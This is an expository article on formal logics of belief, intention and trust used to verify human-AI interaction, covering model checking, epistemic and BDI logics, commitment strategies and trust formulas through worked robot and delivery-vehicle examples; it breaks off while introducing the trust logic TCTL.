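# Formal Logics of Belief, Intention and Trust for Verifying Human-AI Interaction

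## What does it mean to verify a claim about belief, intention or trust?

Formal verification uses mathematics to find out whether a system meets a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model, writes the requirement as a logical formula, and proves or computes whether the formula is true of the model. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed verifying systems with temporal logic, which has operators for time such as "always" and "eventually". In 1981 Allen Emerson and Edmund Clarke automated the check with model checking, a method that tests a formula against every behaviour of the model.

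Most of the formulas that engineers check concern only events, such as a lift never leaving its shaft or every message getting an answer. Systems that include people also raise requirements about what those people know or believe. Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, points to autonomous cars and to airspace shared by piloted and pilotless aircraft, and gives the example of a pilot who may fail to realise that the aircraft has stalled. Testing does not settle whether such requirements are met. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judge testing and simulation alone insufficient to ensure the correctness of autonomous robots in general.

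Logicians express these requirements by adding logical operators, such as K for "knows" and B for "believes", with others for intention and trust. "The human operator will come to know of the fault" can then be written as a formula. Verifying it means computing whether it is true in a model that represents both the machine's behaviour and the human operator's information. The result applies only to knowledge, belief, intention or trust as the logic defines them.

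### Models, temporal formulas and model checkers

The models are state-transition systems, which logicians call Kripke structures. Each has a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation that links every state to its possible successors. A labelling lists the atomic propositions, such as "the gripper is faulty", that are true in each state. A run is an infinite sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the transitions. A robot gripper that works at first and may break permanently can be modelled with two states. The model has one run in which the gripper always works and infinitely many others, one for each step at which it might break.

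Linear temporal logic (LTL) evaluates formulas at positions along a single run:

| Formula | Reading | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at position i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some position j ≥ i |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every position j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j |

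A model satisfies an LTL formula if the formula is true at the start of every run. The lift in *An introduction to model checking* illustrates two common kinds of requirement. The requirement that the lift never moves outside the range of legal floors is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. The requirement that it eventually serves every request is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. A finite test can reveal a violation of safety but not of liveness, because the lift might still serve the request after the test ends.

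Computation tree logic (CTL) evaluates formulas at states and allows for a branching future. It puts a quantifier over runs in front of each temporal operator, either A for "on all runs from here" or E for "on some run from here". For the gripper, EF fault is true at the start because the gripper may break, and AF fault is false because it may never break. Some CTL formulas have no LTL equivalent. One is AG EF working, which is true when the system can return to working order from every state it can reach.

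Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) needs a model whose transitions have probabilities. Its operator P≥q [ψ] is true in a state if the runs from that state that satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least q; the other comparisons (>, ≤, <) work in the same way. Suppose that, once the gripper has broken, a warning light turns red at each step with probability 0.9. The chance that it is still green after two steps is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so P≥0.99 [F≤2 red], "red within two steps with probability at least 0.99", is true. The CTL formula AF red is false because the light stays green for ever on one run. That run has probability zero, so P≥1 [F red] is still true. The applications that Luckcuck and colleagues list include a swarm of foraging robots, which its designers modelled for PCTL and the model checker PRISM.

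A model checker takes a model with finitely many states and a formula, and has three possible outcomes: the model satisfies the formula, the model violates it and the tool prints a counterexample, or the computer runs out of memory (Katoen, 2007, *Introduction*). Katoen gives an example with three processes that share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and a third sets x to 0 whenever it equals 200. The checker SPIN found a run in which x becomes −1, although the rules seem to keep it between 0 and 200. In that run, x is 200 when the subtracting process tests that it is above 0, but the resetting process sets x to 0 before the subtraction happens. Making each test and its assignment a single indivisible step fixes the error. Human readers and random tests easily miss such an interleaving, and the printed run shows the engineer exactly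 where the error lies.

### Knowledge and belief as relations between states

Temporal operators concern what comes later on a run, while knowledge concerns the alternatives that an agent cannot rule out now. An accessibility relation represents these alternatives by linking each state to the states that the agent considers possible there. The formula K φ is true in a state s if φ is true in every state accessible from s.

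The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the definition with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, which always clucks, and a dog, which never barks, so there are four possible states. When there is a hen and no dog, the clucking rules out the two states without a hen, but Zoe cannot tell the actual state from the one with both animals. She knows that there is a hen, because that is true in both remaining states, but she does not know that there is no dog, because that is true in only one of them. She also knows that she does not know this, because she lacks that knowledge in both states.

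For knowledge in this sense, two states are related when the agent cannot tell them apart. Every state is indistinguishable from itself, so the actual state is always accessible, and whatever an agent knows is true. The relation is also symmetric and transitive, which gives the agent introspection. An agent that knows something knows that it knows it, and an agent that does not know something knows that it does not. Logicians call the resulting system S5. Philosophers dispute whether the introspection principles hold for human beings, and Hintikka, who founded this way of interpreting knowledge in 1962, rejected the one about ignorance. S5 remains the usual choice in computer science.

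Belief has the same truth condition as knowledge but uses a different relation. B φ is true in a state if φ is true in every state compatible with the agent's beliefs there. The actual state need not be one of them, so a belief can be false. The usual system for belief, KD45, keeps introspection but replaces truth with consistency. At least one state is always compatible with the agent's beliefs, so the agent never believes a contradiction.

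Combining knowledge and belief operators in one logic takes care, because some sets of assumptions rule out false beliefs. Kraus and Lehmann showed in 1986 that belief and knowledge coincide if agents know what they do not know, have consistent beliefs, believe whatever they know, and believe that they know whatever they believe. Dropping any one of these assumptions allows belief and knowledge to differ.

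Both operators describe an ideal reasoner that no human matches. If an agent knows φ, then φ is true in every accessible state. If ψ follows logically from φ, then ψ is also true in all those states, so the agent knows ψ. The agent also knows every theorem of logic, because theorems are true in every state. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Hintikka later proposed allowing "impossible possible worlds", which are contradictory states that a limited reasoner fails to rule out. Fagin and Halpern introduced awareness logic in 1987. It treats K as implicit knowledge, which becomes explicit only if the agent is also aware of what it knows.

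Assuming logical omniscience weakens positive verification results more than negative ones. If K φ is false, the person lacks the information to rule out ¬φ, however well they reason. A true K φ means only that the person has enough information to conclude φ, and a tired operator may still not draw that conclusion.

### Interpreted systems

These definitions let a modeller choose whatever accessibility relation gives the desired answer. Interpreted systems remove that freedom by deriving the relation from the agents' local states. *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of them for teams of people and AI agents. Each agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, a protocol that fixes which actions it may take in each local state, and a function that determines its next local state from its current one and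 every agent's actions. The environment counts as one more agent. A global state is a list of all the local states, and an agent cannot distinguish two global states exactly when its own local state is the same in both.

The program, rather than the modeller, thus determines the relation. If a controller's variables have the same values in two situations, the controller cannot tell them apart. Raimondi, following Michael Wooldridge, calls such a semantics computationally grounded.

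Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, had ascribed knowledge to the processors of a computer network in much the same way. In their definition, a processor knows a fact if the fact is true at every point where the processor has the same view. They also thought a narrower definition was useful for some purposes, in which a processor knows only what is stored explicitly in its database. Under the first definition, a processor can know a fact that appears nowhere in its memory, if the fact follows from what does.

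A program's local state can be looked up, but whoever builds the model has to decide what a person's local state contains. They usually simplify it drastically, including only what the person can see and perhaps what the person remembers.

### A gripper and a status light

A robot's gripper works at first but may break permanently. A person nearby sees only a status light, which is green or red. In the first design, the light turns red one step after the gripper breaks and stays red. The system has three reachable global states.

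| State | Gripper | Light | States the person considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | working | green | s0, s1 |
| s1 | faulty | green | s0, s1 |
| s2 | faulty | red | s2 |

The system can stay in s0 or move from s0 to s1. It moves from s1 to s2 and then stays in s2. The fourth combination, a working gripper with a red light, never occurs. The person's local state is the colour of the light, so the accessibility relation links s0 and s1 to each other and every state to itself.

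The requirement "whenever there is a fault, the person eventually knows it" is written G (fault → F K fault). Evaluation starts with the innermost part, K fault. It is false in s0 and s1, because the person considers s0 possible in both and the gripper works in s0. It is true in s2, where the person considers only s2 possible. F K fault is therefore true in s2 and in s1, which is one step before s2. The implication is also true in s0, because there is no fault there. It is therefore true in every reachable state, so the model satisfies the requirement.

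In the second design, the light is broken and always shows green. State s2 is unreachable, and from s1 the system can only stay in s1. The person still cannot tell s0 from s1, so K fault is false everywhere. A model checker would return the run s0, s1, s1 and so on, in which the gripper breaks at the first step and the person never finds out.

The gripper behaves the same way in both designs, and only the person's information differs. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes a similar pair of hiring processes. The applicants and the recruiter act the same way in both versions, but in only one can an applicant see afterwards what the recruiter was looking for, and so know why they got no offer.

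The plain temporal formula G (fault → F red) is also true of the first design and false of the second, but it does not rule out false alarms. If the light can also turn red while the gripper works, the temporal formula remains true because every fault still leads to a red light. The knowledge formula becomes false, since a person who sees red can no longer tell whether the gripper is working.

Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, proved a version of this observation with a deadline, in which the observer must know of a fault within D steps. The formula for this requirement is true of a system exactly when there is an alarm rule that uses only the observer's observations, never fires before a fault has occurred, and stays on from D steps after any fault.

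The deadline matters in practice because a warning that is certain to come, but at no set time, is of little use to someone working within reach of a robot arm. Bollig and colleagues describe a system in which every fault is followed by an observation that reveals it, but after a delay that can be arbitrarily long. The "eventually" version of the claim is true of that system, but the version with a fixed deadline D is false for every D.

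Whether the requirement holds also depends on what the person is assumed to remember. Suppose the light flashes red once after a fault and then stays green. If the person's local state is only the current colour, they know of the fault during the flash but not afterwards, so the requirement fails. If their local state includes everything they have seen so far, which logicians call perfect recall, the knowledge lasts. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that under perfect recall an agent who once knows a fact will always know that it was true. Whether a human operator remembers one red flash from two hours ago is a question for psychologists, but the modeller assumes an answer when choosing the local state.

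So far the person has also known which design was in use, because K ranges over the states of one model. To represent doubt about the light, the modeller puts both designs into a single model and lets the initial state determine which one is in use. A person who sees red then still knows of the fault, but one who sees green can't tell whether there is a fault, so the model fails the requirement because of the runs on which the light is broken. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) met this problem in fault detection for satellites, in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*. Their stock example is a burnt-out bulb, which nobody can detect until someone tries to switch it on. Few real systems let an observer detect every fault on every run, so Bozzano and colleagues set a weaker requirement, that the detector raise the alarm on those runs where the observations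 leave no doubt.

The model needs a belief relation when the person wrongly assumes the light is reliable. In s1 of the broken design, the gripper is faulty, but the only state compatible with the person's beliefs is s0, where it works. B working is therefore true in s1. The local states determine only which states the person cannot tell apart, so the modeller must also specify which of those the person considers plausible.

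Operators for intention and trust need further additions of this kind. PRTL*, the probabilistic logic of trust that Akintunde and colleagues summarise, gives agents goals and intentions and assigns a probability to one agent's trust in another.

### The model and the real system

All these verdicts are theorems about a model, which is a list of states and arrows. Katoen warns that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system", and calls testing an essential complement because model checking does not examine the finished product. In the status light example, the tool would still report success if the model were wrong. A loose wire might turn the real lamp red while the gripper works. The system then has a state that the model lacks, and a person who sees red knows less than the model checker reported. Or the person might spend half the shift facing the other way, in which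 case the colour of the lamp is not the person's local state.

A model can also contain runs that are impossible in reality, because, as Bollig notes, modellers often include several possible transitions when they do not know what the environment will do. This is safe for a purely temporal requirement on all runs, since a formula that is true of every run in the model is also true of the real ones. Requirements about knowledge are more complicated, because every extra run adds an alternative that an agent cannot exclude. "The person eventually knows of the fault" becomes harder to satisfy, so a positive result still holds. But a requirement of ignorance, such as that an eavesdropper never learns a secret, becomes easier to satisfy, so a model with extra runs can pass when the real system would fail.

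Engineers verifying a machine can start from a description that already exists. In *Verifying Fault Tolerance and Self-Diagnosability of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues started from the engineers' own simulation model of Autosub6000, a robot submarine for deep-ocean exploration. They used a compiler to convert it into a model with discrete states, injected faults automatically and checked the result with MCMAS, a model checker for interpreted systems. Their conclusions apply to the real vehicle only as far as the simulation and the conversion were accurate. But there is seldom a simulation of the human in a human–robot model, so somebody has to write down what the person sees, remembers and takes for granted. An error there can reverse the verification result just as an error about the robot can.

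## How do these logics define intention and commitment?

Belief operators represent what an agent takes to be true, but not what it will do about it. A technician who knows that a robot's gripper is broken may repair it, report it or ignore it. Logics of intention add operators for what the agent intends to do, and most of them start from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

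Bratman argued that an intention is a separate state of mind, whereas most earlier philosophical theories had explained it as a combination of beliefs and desires. His reason was that an intention controls what a person does, while even a strong desire only influences it. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) gives the example of a trip to Paris. Someone may want to go there next spring and also want to spend the same week in Spain. Once they intend to go to Paris, they stop comparing the two and turn down whatever would clash with the trip. They also start to work out how to get there, first choosing a weekend, then the train rather than the plane, then a particular train.

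Bratman's explanation is that people lack the time to work out the best action at every moment, and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. They therefore tend to keep an intention rather than reconsider it. They still give it up when they have achieved it, come to believe it is impossible, or abandon a larger intention that it served.

### Intention as a persistent goal

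Cohen and Levesque turned this theory into a logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They defined intention in terms of belief, goals, time and action, although Bratman had argued that intention cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

Time in their logic is linear, so each possible world is one complete course of events. Bel φ is the belief operator of the previous section. Goal φ is true if φ is true in every world that the agent has chosen, and the agent may choose only among worlds that it believes possible. Meyer and colleagues give the definitions in a slightly simplified form:

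| Term | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement goal | AGoal φ = Goal F φ ∧ Bel ¬φ | The agent has chosen that φ will become true and believes that it is false now |
| Persistent goal | PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ)) | The agent has this goal and keeps it until it believes that φ is true or that φ will never be true |
| Intention | Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F ∃a Happens(a, φ) | The agent has this persistent goal and believes that it will at some point do an action a after which φ is true |

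A technician has the achievement goal of a working gripper if she believes the gripper is broken and has chosen futures in which it works again. Her goal is persistent if she keeps it at least until she believes either that the gripper works or that it never will. She intends the repair if she also expects to do something that ends with a working gripper.

Cohen and Levesque's full definition lets the agent drop a persistent goal for some further, unspecified reason. Meyer and colleagues explain why this is allowed with the example of a student who has forgotten the dormitory key and plans to climb the wall. When another student comes home and opens the door, the first gives up the plan, despite not having climbed the wall and still being able to. Because the definition leaves the reason open, little can be proved about commitment in general.

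The last line of the table is meant to distinguish people who act to bring something about from people who merely wait for it, but the definition has no notion of cause. Suppose someone awake before dawn is certain that the sun will rise and that she will then open the curtains. Sunrise is an achievement goal of hers because she believes the sun is not up yet and it rises in every future she considers possible. She keeps this goal until she sees the sun, and she expects the sun to be up after she opens the curtains, so she intends the sunrise under the simplified definition.

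Sadek and Bretier, whose work Meyer and colleagues summarise, found the same requirement too strict for cooperation. Under it, a robot that calls a technician to fix its gripper and then shuts down does not intend the repair, because nothing the robot itself does ends with the gripper working. They proposed requiring only an action after which φ *eventually* becomes true. This definition counts the robot as intending the repair, but it also counts more cases like the sunrise as intentions.

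Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives the full definition of intending a state of affairs φ. The agent has a persistent goal of having done some sequence of actions e that ended in φ. Just before doing e, the agent must have believed that some sequence of its own actions would bring about φ, and must not have ruled out that e would be that sequence. Under these conditions, an agent cannot fulfill an intention by a lucky accident.

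Creel also reports objections by Munindar Singh. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes that the goal is not yet true. A robot that reaches for a cup and misses believes that it has just reached, so it cannot intend to reach again. Creel's remedy is for agents to intend an action together with a result they have not yet obtained, such as reaching for the cup and touching it. Creel defends the original theory by noting that Cohen and Levesque meant it as a specification for designers, so agents do not have to reason with it themselves. The theory has guided Jennings's industrial robotics application and Tambe's STEAM, an architecture for teams of agents.

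### Intention as a separate relation

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) stayed closer to Bratman and gave intention its own accessibility relation, alongside those for belief and desire. They used the term "goals" for desires that are chosen and mutually consistent. Logics of this kind are called BDI logics, after belief, desire and intention.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, each possible world is a tree with one past and many futures, and the branches represent choices open to the agent. This separates choice from ignorance. If a technician does not know whether a spare part fits, she considers two trees possible, one in which it fits and one in which it doesn't. Within each tree, she can choose to install the part or send it back. The quantifiers A and E work as in CTL. Bel φ, Goal φ and Intend φ are each true at a moment if φ is true at that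 moment in every tree accessible through the corresponding relation.

Two constraints link the relations. For every belief-accessible tree there must be a goal-accessible tree that results from pruning some of its branches, or from pruning none. For every goal-accessible tree there must be an intention-accessible tree related to it in the same way. The agent thus narrows down what could happen to what it wants, and then to what it has committed itself to. These formulas follow from the constraints:

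- Goal EF φ → Bel EF φ: an agent that has the possibility of reaching φ as a goal believes that φ is possible.
- Intend EF φ → Goal EF φ: an agent that intends to have φ within reach also has this as a goal.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the implication between belief and goals is reversed, so whatever the agent believes is automatically a goal. Meyer and colleagues attribute the difference to the two models of time and warn that "goal" does not mean quite the same thing in both logics.

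Branching time also helps with the "Little Nell" problem. A rescuer intends to save Nell from mortal danger and, confident of success, believes that she will be safe. But if she will be safe anyway, the rescuer seems to have no reason to keep intending to save her. In a tree of possible futures, the rescuer can believe that Nell is safe in some futures but not in others, and so still has a reason to intend to save her.

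Rao and Georgeff add axioms that connect intentions to behaviour. An agent that intends to do a single action next will attempt it, although whether the attempt succeeds depends on the environment. Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, since an agent might reasonably postpone the action. Another axiom rules out endless procrastination by requiring the agent to eventually drop every intention, fulfilled or not.

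### When an agent may give up

None of this settles how long an agent should hold on to an intention. Rao and Georgeff treat that as a property in which agents can differ, and they describe three commitment strategies. Each is an axiom of the form

Intend AF φ → A (Intend AF φ W *stop*)

where W is a weak "until", which is also true if the stopping condition never arrives. In words, an agent that intends φ to come about on every future keeps this intention, whatever happens, unless the stopping condition becomes true.

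| Strategy | Stopping condition | The agent may give up once it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Bel φ | believes that it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | Bel φ ∨ ¬Bel EF φ | believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible |
| Open-minded | Bel φ ∨ ¬Goal EF φ | believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Suppose a robot intends to deliver a cup and its user calls the delivery off. An open-minded robot can drop the goal and, with it, the intention. A single-minded robot must keep the intention as long as it believes it can still deliver the cup. Single-minded commitment is close to the simplified form of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal.

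An agent must believe that whatever it intends is possible, so a blindly committed robot must keep believing that it can deliver the cup until it believes that it has done so. The axiom against procrastination also forces it to drop the intention eventually. Rao and Georgeff prove that the robot will therefore come to believe on every future that it has delivered the cup, even if its gripper breaks on the way. If the agent's beliefs are also assumed to be true, the theorem guarantees that the robot succeeds. The axioms therefore cannot describe a blindly committed robot that sometimes fails and notices it.

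The theorem needs a further premise for the other two types of agent. A single-minded agent must keep believing that success is possible, and an open-minded agent must keep having the goal. Rao and Georgeff admit that these results are less useful than one would like, because the proofs never use the axiom that links intention to action, so the agent could succeed without doing anything.

Singh made the same criticism of Cohen and Levesque. In his example, Singh has a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe that this is impossible, and he is right whenever he believes that it has happened. Cohen and Levesque assumed that nobody keeps a goal forever, so Singh must eventually drop this one. He can do so only when he correctly believes that Kohl is at the summit, so Kohl must get there even if neither man tries to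 make it happen.

Rao and Georgeff's own repair is a theorem about single-minded agents that perform only intended actions. Such an agent will eventually believe it has succeeded if, after each action, it still believes what it had expected to believe about reaching its goal. This ties success to the agent's actions, but only when nothing unexpected changes those beliefs.

### The side-effect problem

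A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. She does not intend the pain, and she would be glad to avoid it. A logic of intention should therefore allow both of these to be true without making her intend p:

- Intend AF f: she intends to have the filling.
- Bel AG (f → p): she believes that a filling always comes with pain.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, which has no A or E, the patient does acquire the *goal* of pain, because she may choose only among worlds she believes possible, and the filling hurts in all of them. Cohen and Levesque block the inference from this goal to an intention by requiring that an intended goal be persistent. If she hears of a good anaesthetic, she will stop believing that the filling will hurt and drop the goal of pain, while keeping the goal of the filling. In that case the goal of pain was not persistent, so she did not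 intend it. Awkwardly, whether she intends pain today may depend on whether someone tells her about an anaesthetic tomorrow.

Rao and Georgeff object that this fails for a patient who never stops believing that fillings hurt. Creel lists it as a property of the theory that a persistent goal does not carry over to its side effects, even when the agent always believes in the connection. Both are right, because such a patient ordinarily intends the pain, but there are exceptions. In the ordinary case, she knows that she is free of pain until the filling, believes throughout that it will hurt, and has it done. She keeps the goal of pain until she believes that she is in pain, so the goal is persistent. She also expects an action of her own to end in a filling and therefore in pain, so she intends the pain by the simplified definition. The exceptions include a patient who is already in pain, and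 so cannot have pain as an achievement goal, and one who gives up on the filling.

Rao and Georgeff avoid this because their constraint runs in one direction only. Every belief-accessible tree needs a goal-accessible counterpart, but there may be further goal-accessible trees that match nothing the agent believes possible. A model with three trees is enough:

| Tree | Accessible for | Futures it contains |
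|---|---|---|
| b | belief | a filling with pain; no filling |
| g1 | goals and intentions | a filling with pain |
| g2 | goals and intentions | a filling without pain |

The tree g1 is b with one branch pruned, so the model meets the constraints. The patient believes that fillings hurt, because that is true throughout b. She intends the filling, because every future in g1 and g2 contains a filling, but she does not intend the pain, because there is none in g2. Cohen and Levesque's constraint would forbid g2, since the patient does not believe that such a world is possible. Without g2, she would intend the pain in Rao and Georgeff's logic too.

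Their solution does not extend to logical consequences. Since intention has the same kind of truth condition as belief, an agent intends every logical truth and everything that follows logically from what it intends. Cohen and Levesque's agents never intend a logical truth, because they would first have to believe that it is false. Su and colleagues block side effects with a different semantics for preference, but according to Meyer and colleagues, this has the drawback that an agent can prefer to have both φ and ψ without preferring to have φ.

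### From possible worlds to running programs

Critics call these possible worlds artificial, and the patient's tree g2 is an example. Nothing about the patient determines that the model should contain a painless filling; the modeller adds it to get the right answer. Interpreted systems removed the modeller's freedom to choose the worlds for knowledge, but BDI logics have no comparable rule for goals and intentions. Creel, following Michael Wooldridge, describes the problem as a lack of architectural grounding, meaning that the worlds correspond to nothing in the agent's design.

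People were building BDI systems at the same time. An early example, Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, was first applied to fault detection on the Space Shuttle. But Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, wrote that theories of rational agents and their implementations had developed with "little or no connection between them". Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, still found that neither side had influenced the other, and that logicians had reached no consensus on intention. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* is more positive, crediting innovations in semantics with leading to new features in the programming languages.

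Those languages offer an answer to the grounding objection, because they store beliefs and intentions as data. Qu and Veres (2018), in *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, describe a typical robot agent modelled on the language AgentSpeak. It has a belief base, which is a list of the statements it currently holds true or false, and a set of rules for drawing conclusions from them. It also has a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. A plan for the delivery robot might look like this:

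cup requested : gripper working ← grasp cup, carry cup, hand over cup

When the belief "cup requested" appears, the program looks up this plan and checks the belief base for "gripper working". If the plan applies, the agent can commit to it. The agent's intentions are the plans it has committed to.

A programmer can then inspect the robot's memory to find out whether it intends to deliver the cup. The side-effect problem also disappears. The robot may believe that carrying the cup will block the corridor, but its intention set contains no plan to block the corridor.

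Belief and intention have slightly different meanings here than in the logics. A stored list need not contain the consequences of its entries, so the agent is not logically omniscient, and the list may contradict the agent's rules. This resembles the narrower, database definition of knowledge that Halpern and Moses considered. The logics assume consistency, but here it has to be checked. Qu and Veres translate beliefs and rules into a transition system and use model checking to search for contradictions, either during the robot's design or while it is running.

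Commitment is also a property that an agent program may or may not have. AgentSpeak, for example, allows an agent to drop an intention when single-minded commitment would require the agent to keep it. Model checkers for agent programs can test for such differences.

Some work has brought the logics and the programs closer together. Meyer and colleagues report that Hindriks and colleagues found an almost perfect match between Cohen and Levesque's logic and GOAL, an agent programming language. The main exception was persistence, which GOAL cannot express. In the logic KARO, agents have an agenda of actions, with explicit operations for adding and removing commitments, and cannot remove an action they still intend. This avoids defining persistence over an endless future. Leask's *GROVE* defines how an agent revises its intentions in terms of the possible future executions of its plans, so the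 possible worlds come from the program and the modeller no longer has to invent them.

All of this requires an agent written in such a language. People have no plan library that an engineer could read, so a model of a human operator's intentions still rests on the modeller's assumptions. Many recent AI agents have no plan library either. In the 2026 version of *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), Boer and Sileno find surprisingly little of the earlier research on multi-agent systems in today's agents built on language models. They say that recovering an explicit symbolic representation from an opaque learned model is an unresolved problem. Other researchers define intention by behaviour instead. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), for example, Cano Córdoba does this with an "intention quotient" for probabilistic agents.

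## How can trust be written as a formula?

Belief and intention operators can be nested, so a formula can describe what one agent believes about another's intentions. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, define trust as a combination of such beliefs with a goal. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, summarise the theory in four conditions. An agent i, the trustor, trusts an agent j, the trustee, to do an action α in order to achieve φ if:

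1. i has the goal φ;
2. i believes that j is able to do α;
3. i believes that j will achieve φ by doing α;
4. i believes that j intends to do α.

A customer who trusts a shop to send a book wants the book, believes that the shop both can send it and intends to, and believes that the book will arrive if the shop sends it. Wanting the book separates trust from prediction. Someone who foresees what another person will do, but wants nothing from it, does not trust that person.

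Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, add further beliefs, for example that the trustee will not change its mind and is confident of its own ability. They were arguing against economists who reduce trust to an estimate of how likely the other party is to perform. They point out that an anxious father would ask his son about a schoolmate's character and upbringing, not how probable it is that the schoolmate will assault his daughter. The right response to a low estimate also depends on the reasons for it, since doubts about a trustee's motives call for different measures from doubts about the circumstances. Castelfranchi and Falcone do allow for degrees of trust, which they calculate from the trustor's certainty in each belief.

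Akintunde and colleagues describe an autonomous delivery vehicle that has always succeeded before but now has a low battery, which makes a good test case for comparing formal versions of trust. In the version used here, the battery is either charged or flat, and a clerk who wants a parcel delivered can see only a charge display, which sometimes reads "full" when the battery is flat.

| State | Battery | Display | Can the vehicle deliver? |
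|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | charged | full | yes |
| s2 | flat | full | no |
| s3 | flat | empty | no |

The vehicle's record is equally good in all three states, so it does not distinguish them. In each state, the vehicle has declared the goal of delivering the parcel. The clerk has no doubts about the display, so in s1 and s2 she believes the battery is charged. The actual state is s2.

### Trust built from beliefs and goals

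Herzig and colleagues turn the four conditions into a formula. They take goals and intentions from Cohen and Levesque, and actions from dynamic logic, which describes what is true after an action. Pref_i φ means that φ is true in all the futures that i has chosen. After(j:α, φ) means that φ is true after every possible performance of α by j, and Does(j:α) means that j is about to do α. "Occurrent trust", which is trust that j will act here and now, is the conjunction of four formulas:

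| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pref_i F φ |
| Ability | Bel_i ¬After(j:α, ⊥) |
| Power | Bel_i After(j:α, φ) |
| Intention | Bel_i Pref_j Does(j:α) |

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction. If j cannot do α, there are no performances of α, so anything, even ⊥, is true after all of them. The second formula therefore means that i believes j can do α. Without it, a clerk who knew that the battery was flat would still satisfy the third formula. She would believe that the parcel is delivered after every possible trip, because there are no possible trips.

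In s2 the clerk trusts the vehicle. She wants the parcel delivered and believes that the vehicle can deliver it and is about to. Three of the four conditions concern only her beliefs and can hold even if those beliefs are false, so trust in this sense can be misplaced. The formula implies that she expects the parcel to arrive, but not that it will.

In s3 the clerk sees that the battery is flat and no longer trusts the vehicle to deliver now, although she may still think it a good vehicle. Herzig and colleagues represent this continuing good opinion as "dispositional trust". The trustor believes that whenever certain conditions are met, the trustee will be able to do α, will achieve φ by doing it, and will intend to do it. She need not have φ as a goal now, as long as she does not rule out having it one day. Herzig and colleagues prove that dispositional trust becomes occurrent trust when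 the trustor has the goal and believes that all the conditions are met. A long record of deliveries can support the clerk's dispositional trust, but she does not have occurrent trust in s3 because one of the conditions is a charged battery.

Reputation has the same structure as dispositional trust, with a group's goals and beliefs in place of an individual's. Herzig and colleagues take a group's belief to be something its members publicly accept, whatever they think privately. The vehicle can therefore have an excellent reputation at the depot while the clerk does not trust it. People can also manufacture reputations. Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2024), in *Support + Belief = Decision Trust*, mention a restaurant that reached first place in London on Tripadvisor in 2017 although it served fake food.

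### Trust as a starting point

Liau (2003), in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems*, reverses the order of explanation and uses trust to account for beliefs. Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, set out the logic's three operators. B_i φ means that i believes φ, I_ij φ that j has informed i that φ, and T_ij φ that i trusts j's judgement on whether φ is true. The key axiom connects them:

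(B_i I_ij φ ∧ T_ij φ) → B_i φ

In words, if i believes that j has told it φ, and trusts j on φ, then i believes φ.

Trust is a primitive in this logic. For each state and each pair of agents, the model lists the propositions on which one agent trusts the other. The list needs little structure, so trusting someone on "φ and ψ" does not entail trusting them on φ. The trustor need not consider the trustee sincere or competent, but Liau offers an optional axiom, called cautious trust, that requires both. Under it, if i trusts j on φ, then i believes that j reports φ only if j believes it, and that j believes φ only if φ is true. Leturc and Bonnet's *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity* has a separate operator for trust in sincerity. Another optional axiom extends trust on φ to trust on ¬φ. This is not always reasonable, since the clerk might trust a vehicle's report of a flat battery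 but not its report of a full one.

Suppose the vehicle informs the clerk that it will deliver the parcel. If, in the model, she trusts the vehicle on this proposition, she believes it. If she sees an empty display and does not believe the proposition, the axiom implies that she does not trust the vehicle on this point. The logic can thus derive beliefs and distrust, but it cannot derive trust from the vehicle's record because it has no axiom about such evidence.

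Dastani and colleagues add two ways of acquiring trust. In their example, an investor needs the current interest rate and has found three web services of unknown quality. He asks each for the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, which he already knows. If a service answers correctly, he trusts it on exchange rates, and also on interest rates because both belong to the topic of finance. The method assumes that no service gains by appearing trustworthy when it is not. The clerk could reason in the same way from earlier deliveries to today's, since the topic is the same. In s2 she would be wrong, even without any deception by the vehicle, because the battery is not the same as before.

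Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues also take trust as given, but they make it a relation between states. Akintunde and colleagues describe their logic, TCTL, as an extension of CTL for interpreted systems. For every trustor and trustee, the model contains an accessibility relation for trust. Two operators use it:
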